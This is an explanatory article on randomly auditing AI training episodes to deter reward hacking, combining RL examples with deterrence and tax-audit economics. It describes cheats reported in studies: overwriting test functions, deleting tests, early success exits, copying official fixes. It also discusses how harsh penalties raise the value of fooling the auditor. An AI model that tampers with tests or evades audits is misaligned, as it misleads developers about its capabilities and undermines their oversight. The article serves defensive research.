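# Random costly audits of AI training episodes: how often to check measured outcomes against reality, and what happens when the auditor can be fooled

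## What it means to audit a training episode

A random audit is an expensive check that an AI developer runs on a randomly chosen fraction of training episodes to find out whether the results that earned a reward really happened. Audits are needed because much of AI training relies on cheap automatic measurements, and an AI system can learn to produce a good measurement without producing the good result. Tax authorities and factory inspectors face a similar problem. They cannot examine everyone, so they examine a sample and attach consequences to what they find. The study of random audits therefore draws on statistics and the economics of law enforcement as well as machine learning.

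### Rewards and cheap measurements

In reinforcement learning, the system being trained, called the agent, takes actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores what it did. One complete attempt is an episode. For a language model, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an episode is one prompt and one completion, and the reward applies to the whole response rather than to individual words. The agent's policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action it could take. In a language model, the policy is the network, which has adjustable parameters. After each batch of episodes, the training algorithm performs an update, a small change to the parameters that makes well-rewarded behaviour more probable.

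"Well-rewarded" here means better than some baseline. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), takes the baseline from the model's other attempts at the same problem. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used it for the reasoning models that *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. The model answers each question several times, and answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

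A positive advantage makes an answer more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts, and four earn a reward of 3.5 while twelve earn 0.5. The mean is 1.25, so the advantages before division by the standard deviation are +2.25 for the four and −0.75 for the twelve. The update strengthens whatever the four answers did, regardless of how they earned their 3.5.

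Each answer has to be graded quickly because training requires so many. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in that project, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million graded answers. DeepSeek graded by rule, for instance by running code against predefined test cases. If an engineer spent one hour on each answer instead, the grading would take roughly 2,700 working years. DeepSeek also avoided using neural networks to grade reasoning tasks because it had found that such graders could be exploited in large-scale training, though fixed rules can be exploited too.

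### A coding model that grades itself

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating measurements to make it look as if it achieved a good outcome when it did not. One of its examples is a coding model that tampers with its unit tests, the small programs that check whether code behaves as intended, to force them to pass.

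Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, built this case into a training environment. Their model, Qwen3-4B, receives programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. Each problem statement mentions that a function called `run_tests()` will evaluate the solution. If the model's answer happens to contain a function of that name, the new definition replaces the grader's, and the model's own code then decides whether the model passed. *SimHack* (2026), which studies the same loophole, writes the reward in one line:

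$$r = 0.5\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{compiles}] + 3\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{passes the real tests} \ \lor\ \text{passes the loophole check}]$$

where the loophole check is the `run_tests()` that the model wrote. Solving the problem earns 3.5, and so does a wrong solution with a friendly test. Wong and colleagues added no incentive that favoured the cheat, and the model found several forms of it anyway. Some answers defined a `run_tests()` that returned at once without testing anything. Others printed the test values instead of comparing them, or wrote incorrect tests to match an incorrect solution.

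Tampering is one way to reach a falsified success, which is any episode where the cheap measurement reports success although the intended outcome did not occur. The word implies nothing about intention. A program that passes the tests it faced, and fails on inputs that nobody thought to test, is also a falsified success, though the model left the measurement alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, call both kinds hacks, or accepted errors, and show in a line of algebra why training treats them as well as it treats honest work. Let $p_G$ be the probability that the policy gives a correct answer and $p_H$ the probability that it gives a wrong answer which the measurement accepts. If acceptance earns 1 and rejection 0, the quantity that training maximises is

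$$J = p_G + p_H$$

Any amount of probability can move from $p_G$ to $p_H$ without changing $J$. Training can also raise $J$ while $p_G$ falls, and a developer who watches only the reward curve will mistake this for progress.

Agents have more ways to cheat in larger systems. For environments where an agent must repair a real software project, *Coding or Cheating* (2026) lists several known tricks: agents modify or delete tests, write special cases for the test inputs, or exit early with a status code that signals success. Some look for the official fix instead of working one out. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that its agents downloaded the official fix, and it lists "auditing throughout training" among its defences, along with cleaner environments and adversarial screening.

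### One audited episode

*On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines a verifier as an external procedure that determines whether a solution meets a criterion of correctness. The literature on audits uses two verifiers. The weak verifier is a measurement that takes few resources and sets the reward in every episode. The strong verifier is the audit, which takes more resources and checks more faithfully what happened in one episode. The audit rate, $p$, is the probability that an episode is audited.

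Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, ran audits in the LeetCode environment, and their numbers show what happens to a single answer. In the simplest of the designs they compared, which audits individual answers at random, an episode goes like this:

1. The model writes a wrong solution together with its own `run_tests()`.
2. The weak verifier runs that function, sees a pass and sets the reward at 3.5. An honest failure that compiles would have earned 0.5.
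3. The training program draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it exceeds the audit rate of 0.33, nothing more happens and the 3.5 stands.
4. Otherwise the strong verifier runs the problem's real test suite, and the solution fails.
5. The reward drops from 3.5 to −2.5, and the update uses the new figure.

In this design, the penalty for a caught falsification, measured from the reward for an honest failure, is 3 points, the same as the gain from an uncaught one. If the audit catches only one of the four falsified successes in the group of sixteen described earlier, that answer's advantage (again before division) falls from +2.25 to about −3.4, so the update makes that answer less likely. But averaged over whether the answer is audited, falsifying still earns $0.67 \times 3.5 - 0.33 \times 2.5$, or about 1.5, three times the reward of an honest failure.

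Li and colleagues audit only claimed successes, since a model gains nothing by faking a failure. This requires fewer audits while the model still fails often. The selection of episodes also has to be unpredictable, because a policy that could tell in advance which episodes the strong verifier would check could behave well in those and cheat in the rest.

An audit can cover an episode's outcome, the agent's conduct, or both. Wong and colleagues separately count correct answers that overwrite the tests. An audit of outcomes would accept these answers because the code passes the real tests. It would also accept a working repair that an agent had copied from the internet. A developer who objects to the conduct as well as to the false result needs an audit that covers conduct.

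The LeetCode audit is a laboratory stand-in for more demanding audits. The real test suite takes so little compute that Li and colleagues could run it on every episode for their own records, so they can report the true rate of falsification. Training received only the share of verdicts that the budget allowed. Outside the laboratory, the strong verifier might be an engineer who spends an afternoon reading code, and nobody would know the true rate.

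### Where the idea comes from

Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, proposed the scheme for AI training in a 2016 blog post, *Semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The developer has a "ground truth" procedure for judging episodes that is too expensive to use routinely, so they apply it to episodes chosen at random. The agent's task is to do well by that procedure on all episodes, including the great majority that the developer doesn't check.

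This means that signals that are easier to collect than an audit become evidence of good behaviour rather than its definition. Suppose a robot's owner presses a button when pleased. In ordinary reinforcement learning the button press is the reward, so a robot that seizes the button has done as well as it can. Christiano instead treats the press as evidence. The robot can learn from it because a press normally predicts a good result in an audit, and a robot that presses the button itself only makes the press less informative. Christiano's test case was a game whose score display the agent can manipulate. The agent can use the display to learn the game but gains nothing by altering it, provided the reward in the labelled episodes follows the real score.

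The proposal reached a wider audience the same year through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-wrote. Its section on "scalable oversight" considers an office-cleaning robot. The real objective is how happy the user would be after a few hours of close inspection, but training has to rely on a quicker check, whether any dirt is visible. The paper argues that the robot would learn not to hide a mess under the rug, because doing so breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward. It also warns that an agent that learns only from episodes labelled with the real reward will generally learn very slowly, so the approach depends on getting some use out of the unlabelled ones. As a starting experiment, it suggests simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes.

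In Christiano's version, the easily measured signal never earns reward by itself, so an agent that tampers with it earns nothing even in unaudited episodes. Li and colleagues instead give a reward of 3.5 for every unaudited pass. This keeps reward plentiful during training, but each unaudited falsification reinforces the habit of falsifying, and the audits have to outweigh that effect.

The Arbital page *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a related proposal by Christiano for systems already in use. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it consults a person with a small probability, say 0.001%. Otherwise it predicts what the person would have said and acts on the prediction. This lets one overseer cover a great many machines and still think carefully about each case they review. Christiano told Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, that a good evaluation could take "several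 hours analyzing a decision that the machine made in one second". At 0.001%, a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's would produce about 53 consultations. Whether so few could teach a system anything depends on how well it already predicts human judgement, and Christiano accepted that a weak predictor might need to consult people regularly.

### Estimating, correcting, deterring

A developer can use audits to find out how much falsification there is, to repair the training signal, or to remove the incentive to falsify results. These uses require very different numbers of audits.

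The least demanding use of audits is to estimate how often the routine measurement passes false outcomes. Suppose it passes 10,000 episodes, a developer audits 100 of them at random, and 12 prove false. The estimated rate is 12%, give or take about 6 percentage points. The margin would be almost the same with a million passes, because it depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the share of episodes audited. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a refined version of this method for judging AI agents. An automatic judge scores every episode, a model predicts from that score whether the agent really succeeded, and human audits at known probabilities correct the predictions. The result is unbiased even if the prediction model is wrong, because its validity depends on the random selection of audits, which the evaluator controls. Such estimates matter for claims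 like the one Cawley (2026) relays in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Testing that claim requires checking outcomes with something better than the reward. Estimates are less informative when falsification is rare, since finding none in 100 audits is still compatible with a rate of nearly 3%.

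Correcting the training signal is harder, because an audit changes the reward only in the episodes it checks. At an audit rate of 1%, 99 of every 100 falsified successes still enter the update with full reward. If the audit only lowers the reward for a caught falsification to 0.5, the reward for an honest failure, the average reward for falsifying falls from 3.5 to 3.47. A developer can compensate for the unaudited episodes by dividing each correction by the audit rate, which gives the right average but makes the signal noisier.

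Economists usually model deterrence with a taxpayer who knows the odds of an audit and weighs them before filing. Cheating is deterred when the audit rate and the penalty are together large enough that it no longer brings a gain on average. A language model in training need not know that audits exist, because the penalty acts through training updates after an audit has caught it falsifying a result. A trick that has never been audited therefore carries no penalty. The same condition on the average gain still applies, which is why an audit rate that is ample for estimation can fail to deter cheating. How high the rate must be depends on what the developer wants the audits for and how severe a penalty the training can tolerate.

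All of these calculations assume the audit's verdict is correct. Moya and colleagues define an audit as revealing the correct label, and Li and colleagues assume a reliable strong verifier whose errors do not depend on the policy. Roger and colleagues instead assume that on the hard cases humans no longer understand what the AI did, and no amount of checking reveals the ground truth. Most real audits probably fall between these extremes, with a detection probability $d$ below 1 that a falsified success fails the audit. The other large question is therefore what happens when the auditor can be fooled, since training keeps rewarding the falsifications that pass the audit.

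## How often to audit and how hard to punish: the theory of deterrence

Whether an audit rate of 1% or 50% is enough depends on what happens to the falsifications that the audits catch. Economists worked out the trade-off between frequency of checks and severity of punishment half a century ago, for burglars and tax evaders. Their arithmetic applies almost unchanged to a training run, but their best-known recommendation, to check rarely and punish very hard, applies much less well.

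### Crime as a calculated risk

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. A person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Say the offence brings an income $Y$, in money or satisfaction, and the courts convict with probability $p$ and impose a punishment equivalent to losing a sum $F$. The offender's expected utility is

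$$EU = p\,U(Y-F) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

where the function $U$ converts money into well-being. Raising either $p$ or $F$ lowers this sum, so either should reduce the number of offences. Becker needed no special theory of the criminal mind. In his account criminals have the same basic motivation as other people but face different benefits and costs.

Becker asked how much a society should spend on enforcement, or "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished". His answer is the amount that minimises total loss, which is the harm from offences minus the offenders' gains, plus the cost of catching and punishing offenders. Because police and courts cost money, this amount usually leaves some people undeterred. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, doubted that the offenders' gains belong in the sum, and asked what evidence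 there is that society values the utility someone derives from a murder. Stigler's version fits AI training better, because the reward a model collects for a falsified success is worth nothing to the developer, who cares about the harm from falsification and the cost of the audits.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's model to language models. In the paper, a language model has an incentive to do something when the training signal makes that behaviour locally more probable, whether or not the language model reasons about its rewards.

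### The taxpayer's version

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo adapted Becker's model to income tax in 1972, and Slemrod (2018), in *Tax Compliance and Enforcement*, still describes theirs as the standard framework for the decision to evade. A taxpayer earns $W$, declares $X$ and pays tax at rate $t$ on the declared amount. With probability $p$ the authority audits, discovers the true income and charges a penalty rate $\pi$, which is higher than $t$, on the undeclared part. The taxpayer ends up with

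$$W - tX \ \text{ without an audit}, \qquad W - tX - \pi(W-X) \ \text{ with one,}$$

and chooses the $X$ that gives the highest expected utility. Each undeclared dollar saves $t$ for certain and costs $\pi$ with probability $p$, so hiding at least a little income pays whenever

$$p\,\pi < t$$

At a tax rate of 30% and a penalty rate of 60%, a taxpayer is better off hiding some income if the audit rate is below 50%. Risk aversion, a preference for a certain sum over a gamble with the same average payoff, limits how much the taxpayer hides but doesn't change this threshold, because even a cautious person gains from a favourable bet if the stake is small enough.

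In 1974 Shlomo Yitzhaki made what looks like a small change. In his version the fine is a multiple $f$ of the tax evaded, rather than a fixed share of the income hidden. A taxpayer who hides income $e$ gains $te$ without an audit. With one, the taxpayer repays that sum and also loses $fte$. The average gain is $te\,[(1-p) - pf]$, which is positive when

$$p\,(1+f) < 1$$

The condition does not depend on the tax rate, because the rate scales the gain and the loss equally. In Allingham and Sandmo's model, a higher tax rate had two opposing effects. Each hidden dollar saved more tax while the penalty on it stayed the same, but the taxpayer was also poorer and perhaps less willing to gamble. Yitzhaki's fine removes the first effect, so a higher tax rate reduces evasion, provided that people take smaller gambles when they have less money. Slemrod notes that the direction of the tax rate's effect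 depends on the form of the penalty.

A developer setting rewards must also choose whether the penalty is fixed or scales with the reward. Suppose a pass is worth 3 points more than a failure, and a failed audit loses 3 points. If the developer doubles the value of a pass to encourage work on hard problems but leaves the penalty alone, falsifying becomes more attractive, and the developer must audit more often to deter it. If the penalty doubles too, the required audit rate stays the same.

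### The audit rate that removes the gain

To put this in terms of training, measure every reward from that of an honest failure. A falsified success that no audit examines earns $R$ more, and one that fails an audit earns $L$ less. If the audit always recognises a falsification, the average return to falsifying is $(1-p)R - pL$. It falls to zero or below when

$$p \ \geq\ \frac{R}{R+L}$$

This is Yitzhaki's condition with $L/R$ in place of $f$. If an audit only takes back the gain, $L$ is zero and every episode would have to be audited. The table gives the required audit rate for larger penalties. Its third column applies these penalties to the LeetCode environment, where $R$ is 3 and an honest failure earns 0.5. The last column gives the probability that fifty falsifications in a row all escape audit.

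| Penalty $L$ | Audit rate at which falsifying stops paying | LeetCode reward after a failed audit | Chance that 50 falsifications all escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ | 50% | −2.5 | practically zero |
| $3R$ | 25% | −8.5 | about 1 in 1.8 million |
| $9R$ | 10% | −26.5 | 0.5% |
| $99R$ | 1% | −296.5 | 61% |

At the 33% audit rate in Li and colleagues' simplest design, the penalty would have to be about 6 points instead of 3 to remove the incentive to falsify.

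The condition is a worst case because it compares falsifying with failing. A model that might have solved the problem honestly gives up that chance of reward by cheating. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the required audit rate falls to $(1-q)R/(R+L)$. At 33% audits and $L = R$, falsifying therefore has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt only on problems that the model solves honestly less than about a third of the time. This helps only to a limited extent, because developers most want the model to learn from hard problems. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from problems it always solves, since every attempt earns the same reward and every advantage is zero.

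Agarwal and colleagues reach the same threshold with different symbols. Their "deterrence margin" is

$$p\,(r_A - r_M) - \Omega$$

where $r_A$ is the reward when an audit finds good behaviour or doesn't take place, $r_M$ is the reward when an audit finds misbehaviour, and $\Omega$ is whatever extra the model gets from misbehaving. Behaviour improves when the margin is positive. With $\Omega = R$ and $r_A - r_M = R + L$, this is the condition above. They let $\Omega$ vary from prompt to prompt and over the course of training. In the LeetCode environment anyone can read the gain off the reward formula. When the reward comes from people who prefer a confident answer to an admission of ignorance, nobody knows exactly how much a persuasive falsehood earns, and the developer has to guess at the audit rate or leave a generous margin.

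### Rare audits and enormous penalties

The policies in each row of the table remove the average gain equally well, but the last needs one fiftieth as many audits as the first. Becker concluded that if offenders respond only to the average punishment, $pF$, a government can halve the chance of conviction, double the punishment and save half the cost of catching people. It can repeat this, so the loss to society is smallest with $p$ "arbitrarily close to zero" and a punishment large enough to make up for it. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give the usual form of this result in *law, public enforcement of*: when offenders are indifferent to risk and the state can choose the probability of detection, the best fine is the largest possible one.

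Auditing less often and punishing more heavily could save a great deal of work in training. In a run the size of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, at one hour per audit, checking half of the answers would take about 1,350 working years, and checking 1% would take 27. Yet few governments impose fines as large as a person's entire wealth for minor offences such as illegal parking, and economists have offered several reasons why they shouldn't.

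Polinsky and Shavell recommend fines until they exhaust the offender's wealth, and prison only after that. A model has no wealth to exhaust, so a developer can set a penalty of −296.5 as easily as one of −2.5. But the training algorithm limits the penalty's effect. GRPO, for example, divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks extreme penalties before they affect the parameters.

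The best mix of probability and severity also depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. Making punishment rarer but proportionally heavier deters people who dislike risk more and people who enjoy it less. Becker cited estimates for seven American felonies in which the number of offences usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment. In his model this means that offenders like risk, and the best policy for such offenders is a moderate punishment with a real chance of conviction. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if offenders dislike risk, an enormous, rarely imposed fine is a heavy burden on everyone who offends anyway, and a government that cares about its citizens' welfare should count that burden. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, extends the point to acts such as tax evasion that society would like to stop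 entirely, because deterring everyone often costs more than it is worth, so some people will still offend and bear the risk.

The developer's budget does not count offenders' welfare. Also, in the simplest training algorithms, the size of an update is proportional to the reward, so the average update depends only on the average reward, just as a risk-neutral offender's decision depends only on the expected payoff. In theory, therefore, Becker's advice suits a model in training better than it suits people.

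The penalty balances the undeserved rewards only on average, over many episodes. Becker's offender can be deterred by a penalty he never receives, but a model that learns only from its rewards has to receive the penalty. Stigler gives the probability that someone who offends $n$ times is convicted at least once as $1-(1-p)^n$. At an audit rate of 1%, as the last column of the table shows, a new trick has a 61% chance of getting through its first fifty uses without a penalty, and each rewarded use makes the model more likely to repeat it. The eventual penalty of $99R$ is big enough to cancel ninety-nine undeserved rewards, but it may arrive after the trick has spread to most of the model's answers. At an audit rate of 10%, a trick rarely gets through fifty uses without a penalty. In Becker's limiting case, $p$ approaches zero and the penalty approaches infinity, but a model in training never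 receives the penalty and so is not deterred. How low the audit rate can safely go depends on how fast the model picks up a trick, which the deterrence condition leaves out.

### Mistakes, worse offences and concealment

Polinsky and Shavell also consider courts that make mistakes. If a court acquits a fraction $a$ of the guilty people before it and convicts a fraction $c$ of the innocent, offending pays whenever the gain exceeds

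$$(1-a-c)\,pF$$

Both errors weaken deterrence. Convicting the innocent does so by making honesty less rewarding, as Stigler had also pointed out. Becker said in a later lecture that the state should also weigh the likelihood of punishing innocent people. His original essay mentions that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. An engineer whose verdict would subtract 300 points might similarly hesitate over a borderline case.

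Wrongful punishment happens in training, as when a strict test suite rejects a correct program, but it is a limited argument against heavy penalties because they allow audits to be rarer. Suppose the audit wrongly fails 5% of honest successes. With $L = R$ and audits at 50%, one honest success in 40 receives −2.5 instead of 3.5. With $L = 99R$ and audits at 1%, one in 2,000 receives −296.5. The average loss per honest success is 0.15 points in both cases, but the heavier penalty concentrates it in fewer, larger updates. The average loss can still do harm if the mistakes follow a pattern. Polinsky and Shavell warn that mistaken convictions drive people out of useful activities, and a model could similarly learn to avoid a correct but unusual style of solution that the audit tends to misjudge.

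Stigler objected that maximal penalties remove the incentive to choose a lesser offence over a greater one, which economists call marginal deterrence. If minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, an attacker has no reason to stop at assault. A thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars "had just as well take $5,000". The same problem arises in training. An agent that writes a special case for one awkward test input and an agent that deletes the whole test suite have both falsified a success, and if both lose the same $L$, the penalty does nothing to favour the milder trick. A developer can grade the penalties, but the milder offence then needs more frequent audits. If the penalty is $3R$ for the special case and $9R$ for the deletion, deterring the first takes an audit rate of 25%, while deterring the second takes only 10%. Polinsky and Shavell suggest varying the audit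 rate instead, with the highest rate for the worst offences. That is feasible where an easily detected sign, such as a change to the test files, identifies the episodes that need closer attention.

A heavier penalty also makes it more valuable to escape detection. Distefano and Reito (2025) model tax evasion in *Catch Laffer If You Can* and find that higher fines lead taxpayers to put more effort into concealment, which lowers the chance that an audit succeeds. In training, a falsification that the audit cannot recognise always earns $R$, while a recognisable one averages $(1-p)R - pL$. The difference, $p(R+L)$, is the reward for fooling the auditor. At an audit rate of 33% in the LeetCode environment, raising $L$ from 3 to 27 raises this reward from about 2 points to about 10. If the developer instead lowers the audit rate as the penalty rises, as Becker advised, this reward does not grow.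 At the break-even rate, it is exactly $R$ in every row of the table. Raising the penalty as a precaution when the audit rate is already sufficient mainly strengthens the pressure towards falsifications that the audit misses.

### Why most people pay their taxes

Tax evasion allows a rough check of the theory, and the theory does poorly. Suppose an evader caught by an audit must pay the evaded tax plus a fine of 75% of that tax, the rate that American law sets for civil fraud. By Yitzhaki's condition, evasion pays on average at any audit rate below $1/1.75$, or about 57%.

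Real audit rates are far lower. According to *Compliance presence*, published by the IRS, the American tax authority, audits covered 6.6% of individual taxpayers who reported incomes of $10 million or more for 2021, and 0.9% of those who reported between $1 million and $5 million. For individuals at all income levels, figures from Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, add up to about 307,000 new audits in fiscal 2025. The IRS processed almost 162.8 million individual returns that year, according to WICPA's *IRS highlights achievements in 2025 Data Book report* (2026), so there was roughly one new audit for every 530 returns. To deter a risk-neutral taxpayer at that rate, the fine would have to be more than 500 times the tax evaded. Even at the rate for the richest group, it would have to be 14 times the tax evaded. Yet many taxpayers don't evade tax.

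Risk aversion alone cannot resolve the puzzle, since in this model even a cautious taxpayer should hide some income. One possible explanation is that the overall audit rate understates the risk of detection. Slemrod points out that employers report wages to the tax authority, so in most countries an employee who hides a salary is almost certain to be caught, even without an audit. Authorities also target suspicious returns, so the risk of detection rises with the amount hidden. The nearest equivalent in training would be to take a second inexpensive measurement and concentrate audits on the episodes where it disagrees with the first.

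Taxpayers may also misjudge the odds of an audit. They respond to the audit rate they imagine, and Slemrod cites evidence that the IRS issues a disproportionate number of press releases about enforcement in the weeks before the filing deadline. Prospect theory, which holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and feel losses more keenly than gains, also suggests that a small risk of audit can have a large effect. Some economists find that the theory fits observed evasion better than the standard model does, once they account for the shame of exposure. An AI model that learns only from its rewards does not exaggerate a 1% audit rate in this way, so developers can't rely on that bias to deter it.

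Some people also pay their taxes because they consider it a duty, or because they trust the government and believe that others are paying too. Economists call this tax morale. Slemrod reports a worry that harsh enforcement could weaken it by persuading people that they pay only because they must. A language model may bring some disposition against cheating from its earlier training, but reinforcement learning acts on that disposition directly, and every rewarded falsification weakens it. If morale explains much of why people pay, low audit rates that work for taxpayers could fail badly for a model.

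## The cheapest way to get truthful reports: costly state verification

The deterrence condition gives a single audit rate for fixed rewards. An auditor who can also set the rewards and choose which reports to check most often may need fewer audits to get the same honesty. Economists have studied this choice since the 1970s under the name costly state verification. In training, the easily obtained measurement serves as the report, and it is honest if it matches what happened.

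### Townsend's problem

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) begins by asking why companies borrow by promising a fixed repayment, when a payment that varied with their profits would share the risk better, and why insurance policies leave small losses uncovered. His explanation is that one party sees the outcome for free and the other has to pay to learn it.

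In the lending version of the model, a borrower runs a project with an uncertain return $y$. Before either knows the return, the borrower and lender agree on what the borrower will pay and which returns will lead to an audit. The borrower later sees $y$ and decides whether to ask for an audit. An audit uses resources and reveals $y$ to the lender without error.

Suppose each reported return either always triggers an audit or never does. All unaudited returns must then require the same payment, $C$, because otherwise the borrower would always report the one with the smallest payment. For audited returns, the payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than $C$, or the borrower would report an unaudited return and pay $C$ instead.

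Townsend proved that the best contract of this type audits only when the return falls below some cutoff. This looks like a loan, with $C$ as the promised repayment and the audit as bankruptcy. It also looks like an insurance policy with a deductible, where the policyholder pays a fixed premium and the insurer investigates only large losses. The proof assumes that the borrower is risk-averse and that both parties keep their agreement. If every audit costs the same amount, it also assumes that the lender is indifferent to risk.

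Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, derived the standard debt contract, in which a borrower who cannot make the fixed repayment $C$ surrenders the whole return. In their basic model, the borrower and lender are both indifferent to risk. Taking everything in a bankruptcy reduces the number of audits because the more the lender recovers there, the lower the fixed repayment can be, and fewer borrowers then go bankrupt. The lecture notes *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* add that this contract minimises monitoring costs but is inefficient after the fact. Only borrowers whose projects did badly ask for an audit, so the lender pays to confirm what it could already infer from the request.

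### Why random audits cost less

A project returns either \$100 or \$200, and the lender is to receive \$100 after the bad result and \$150 after the good one. If the lender audits every report of \$100, a borrower who has \$200 and lies loses all of it, while an honest one keeps \$50, which is more than enough to deter lying. If the lender instead audits each report of \$100 with probability $p$, a liar keeps \$100 when not audited, or $100(1-p)$ on average. Honesty leaves the borrower at least as well off once $p$ reaches 50%, so the lender can collect the same payments with half the audits.

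Townsend proved that random audits improve on certain ones when the borrower is risk-averse and there are two possible returns. If an audit is certain, the borrower does strictly worse by lying than by telling the truth, so the parties can lower the audit probability a little without making the lie attractive, and share the savings. Townsend called this a major criticism of the scheme with certain audits, and so of the explanation of debt based on it.

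The minimum audit probability depends on how much a liar can lose. In Townsend's model, if losing everything is infinitely bad for the borrower, audits can be as rare as the parties like. Becker reached the same conclusion, and later work avoids it by limiting the punishment. Sometimes the limit comes from timing. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025) points out that if someone receives a good before the audit, the auditor can't take back the enjoyment they've already had. Slow audits create a similar problem in training. If an engineer needs an afternoon to check an episode, the developer must either delay the update or correct the reward after it has changed the model.

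### Audit rates that depend on the report

Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, asked what the best random scheme looks like. Their title comes from Kurosawa's film *The Seven Samurai*, in which brigands demand tribute from a village whose wealth they don't know. The same model covers a tax office. For each level of wealth $x_i$ that an agent might report, the collector chooses an audit probability $p_i$, a payment $t_i$ if there is no audit, and a payment $f_i$ if an audit confirms the report. An agent whom an audit exposes as a liar loses everything. Honesty is the best policy when

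$$x_i - \big[(1-p_i)\,t_i + p_i f_i\big] \ \geq\ (1-p_j)(x_i - t_j)$$

for every false report $j$ whose payment the agent could afford. The left side is what an honest agent keeps on average, and the right side is what a liar keeps.

Border and Sobel assume that agents and collector are indifferent to risk, that audits make no mistakes and that the collector sticks to the announced scheme. No agent can pay more than their wealth, and the collector never pays an agent. They illustrate their results with three levels of wealth and audits that cost one unit each. With a unit of \$1,000, the scheme that raises the most revenue after audit costs is:

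| Reported wealth | Share of agents | Audit rate | Payment without an audit | Payment after an audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | 50% | 60% | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |
| \$2,000 | 25% | 20% | \$2,000 | nothing |
| \$3,000 | 25% | none | \$2,200 | no audits |

An agent with \$3,000 keeps \$800 by telling the truth. Claiming to have \$2,000 gives an 80% chance of keeping \$1,000, and claiming to have \$1,000 gives a 40% chance of keeping \$2,000. Both lies are worth \$800 on average, no better than honesty. The scheme raises \$1,100 per agent after audit costs, compared with \$1,000 for the best scheme that either always or never audits a given report.

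Two features of the table hold generally under these assumptions. First, audit rates fall as reported wealth rises, and the collector never audits the highest report. The collector audits a report only to stop richer agents from making it, so auditing the highest report would serve no purpose. Second, an honest agent never pays more after an audit than without one, and may pay much less.

This rebate is useful because only honest agents receive it. Suppose the collector charges more when there is no audit and less when an audit confirms the report, so that an honest agent's average payment stays the same. A liar who escapes an audit now pays more, so lying is less attractive and the collector can audit less often.

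Large rebates are appealing in theory for the same reason as Becker's large fines. If the collector could pay agents, the scheme might audit only 1% of those who report \$2,000 and give \$47,500 to each audited agent found to be honest. Average revenue would rise only slightly, to about \$1,124. Rarer audits with larger rewards would bring it closer to \$1,125, but it would never reach that amount. Border and Sobel ruled such schemes out partly because agents would eventually stop believing that the rewards would be paid.

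Their results also depend on indifference to risk. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png (1989) studied risk-averse taxpayers and a government that wants to redistribute income and can commit to its audit policy. They too found that the government should audit some reports at random and reward taxpayers whose reports prove true. But risk-averse people dislike payments that depend on the luck of an audit, which makes extreme rebates less attractive. Border and Sobel report that, under a mild condition on risk aversion, the best scheme exists even if rewards are not capped. It was not known whether audit rates would still always fall as reported income rose.

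Commitment matters even more for rebates than for punishments. Brigands who have searched a village will be reluctant to leave with nothing, even if the villagers told the truth. Border and Sobel show that if the collector can only credibly threaten to take everything after an audit, whatever it finds, random audits have no advantage over deterministic ones.

A developer could use the same kind of rebate in training. In the LeetCode environment, where a pass earns 3 points more than an honest failure, a 3-point penalty deters falsifying only if the developer audits half of all passes. Suppose instead that an unaudited pass earns only 1 point more than a failure, while a pass that an audit confirms earns 9. At an audit rate of 25%, the averages are

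$$\text{honest success: } 0.75\times 1 + 0.25\times 9 = 3, \qquad \text{falsified success: } 0.75\times 1 - 0.25\times 3 = 0$$

The developer has halved the number of audits without increasing the penalty or reducing the average reward for honest work. However, the reward for an honest success now varies between 1 and 9 points, depending on a random draw unrelated to the answer's quality. If unaudited passes received no reward, the scheme would need no penalty and would resemble Christiano's 2016 proposal, in which only audited episodes provide reward.

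### Low incomes and high scores

An auditor should check the reports worth faking. Taxpayers gain by appearing poor, so a tax office is suspicious of low reported incomes. A model in training gains by appearing successful, so a developer should audit the highest measured scores most and need not audit admitted failures. This reverses the pattern in Border and Sobel's table.

Consider 1,000 episodes, of which 400 truly succeed. An audit costs \$50, and the penalty for a failed audit is three times the gain from an undetected falsification, so $L = 3R$. Checking every episode would cost \$50,000. If the model falsifies nothing, checking only the claimed successes costs \$20,000. A developer who audits each kind of claim either always or never could not spend less, because the model could safely falsify any claim that is never audited. With random audits, the developer can check a quarter of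 the claims for \$5,000, which at this penalty is enough to remove the expected gain from falsifying.

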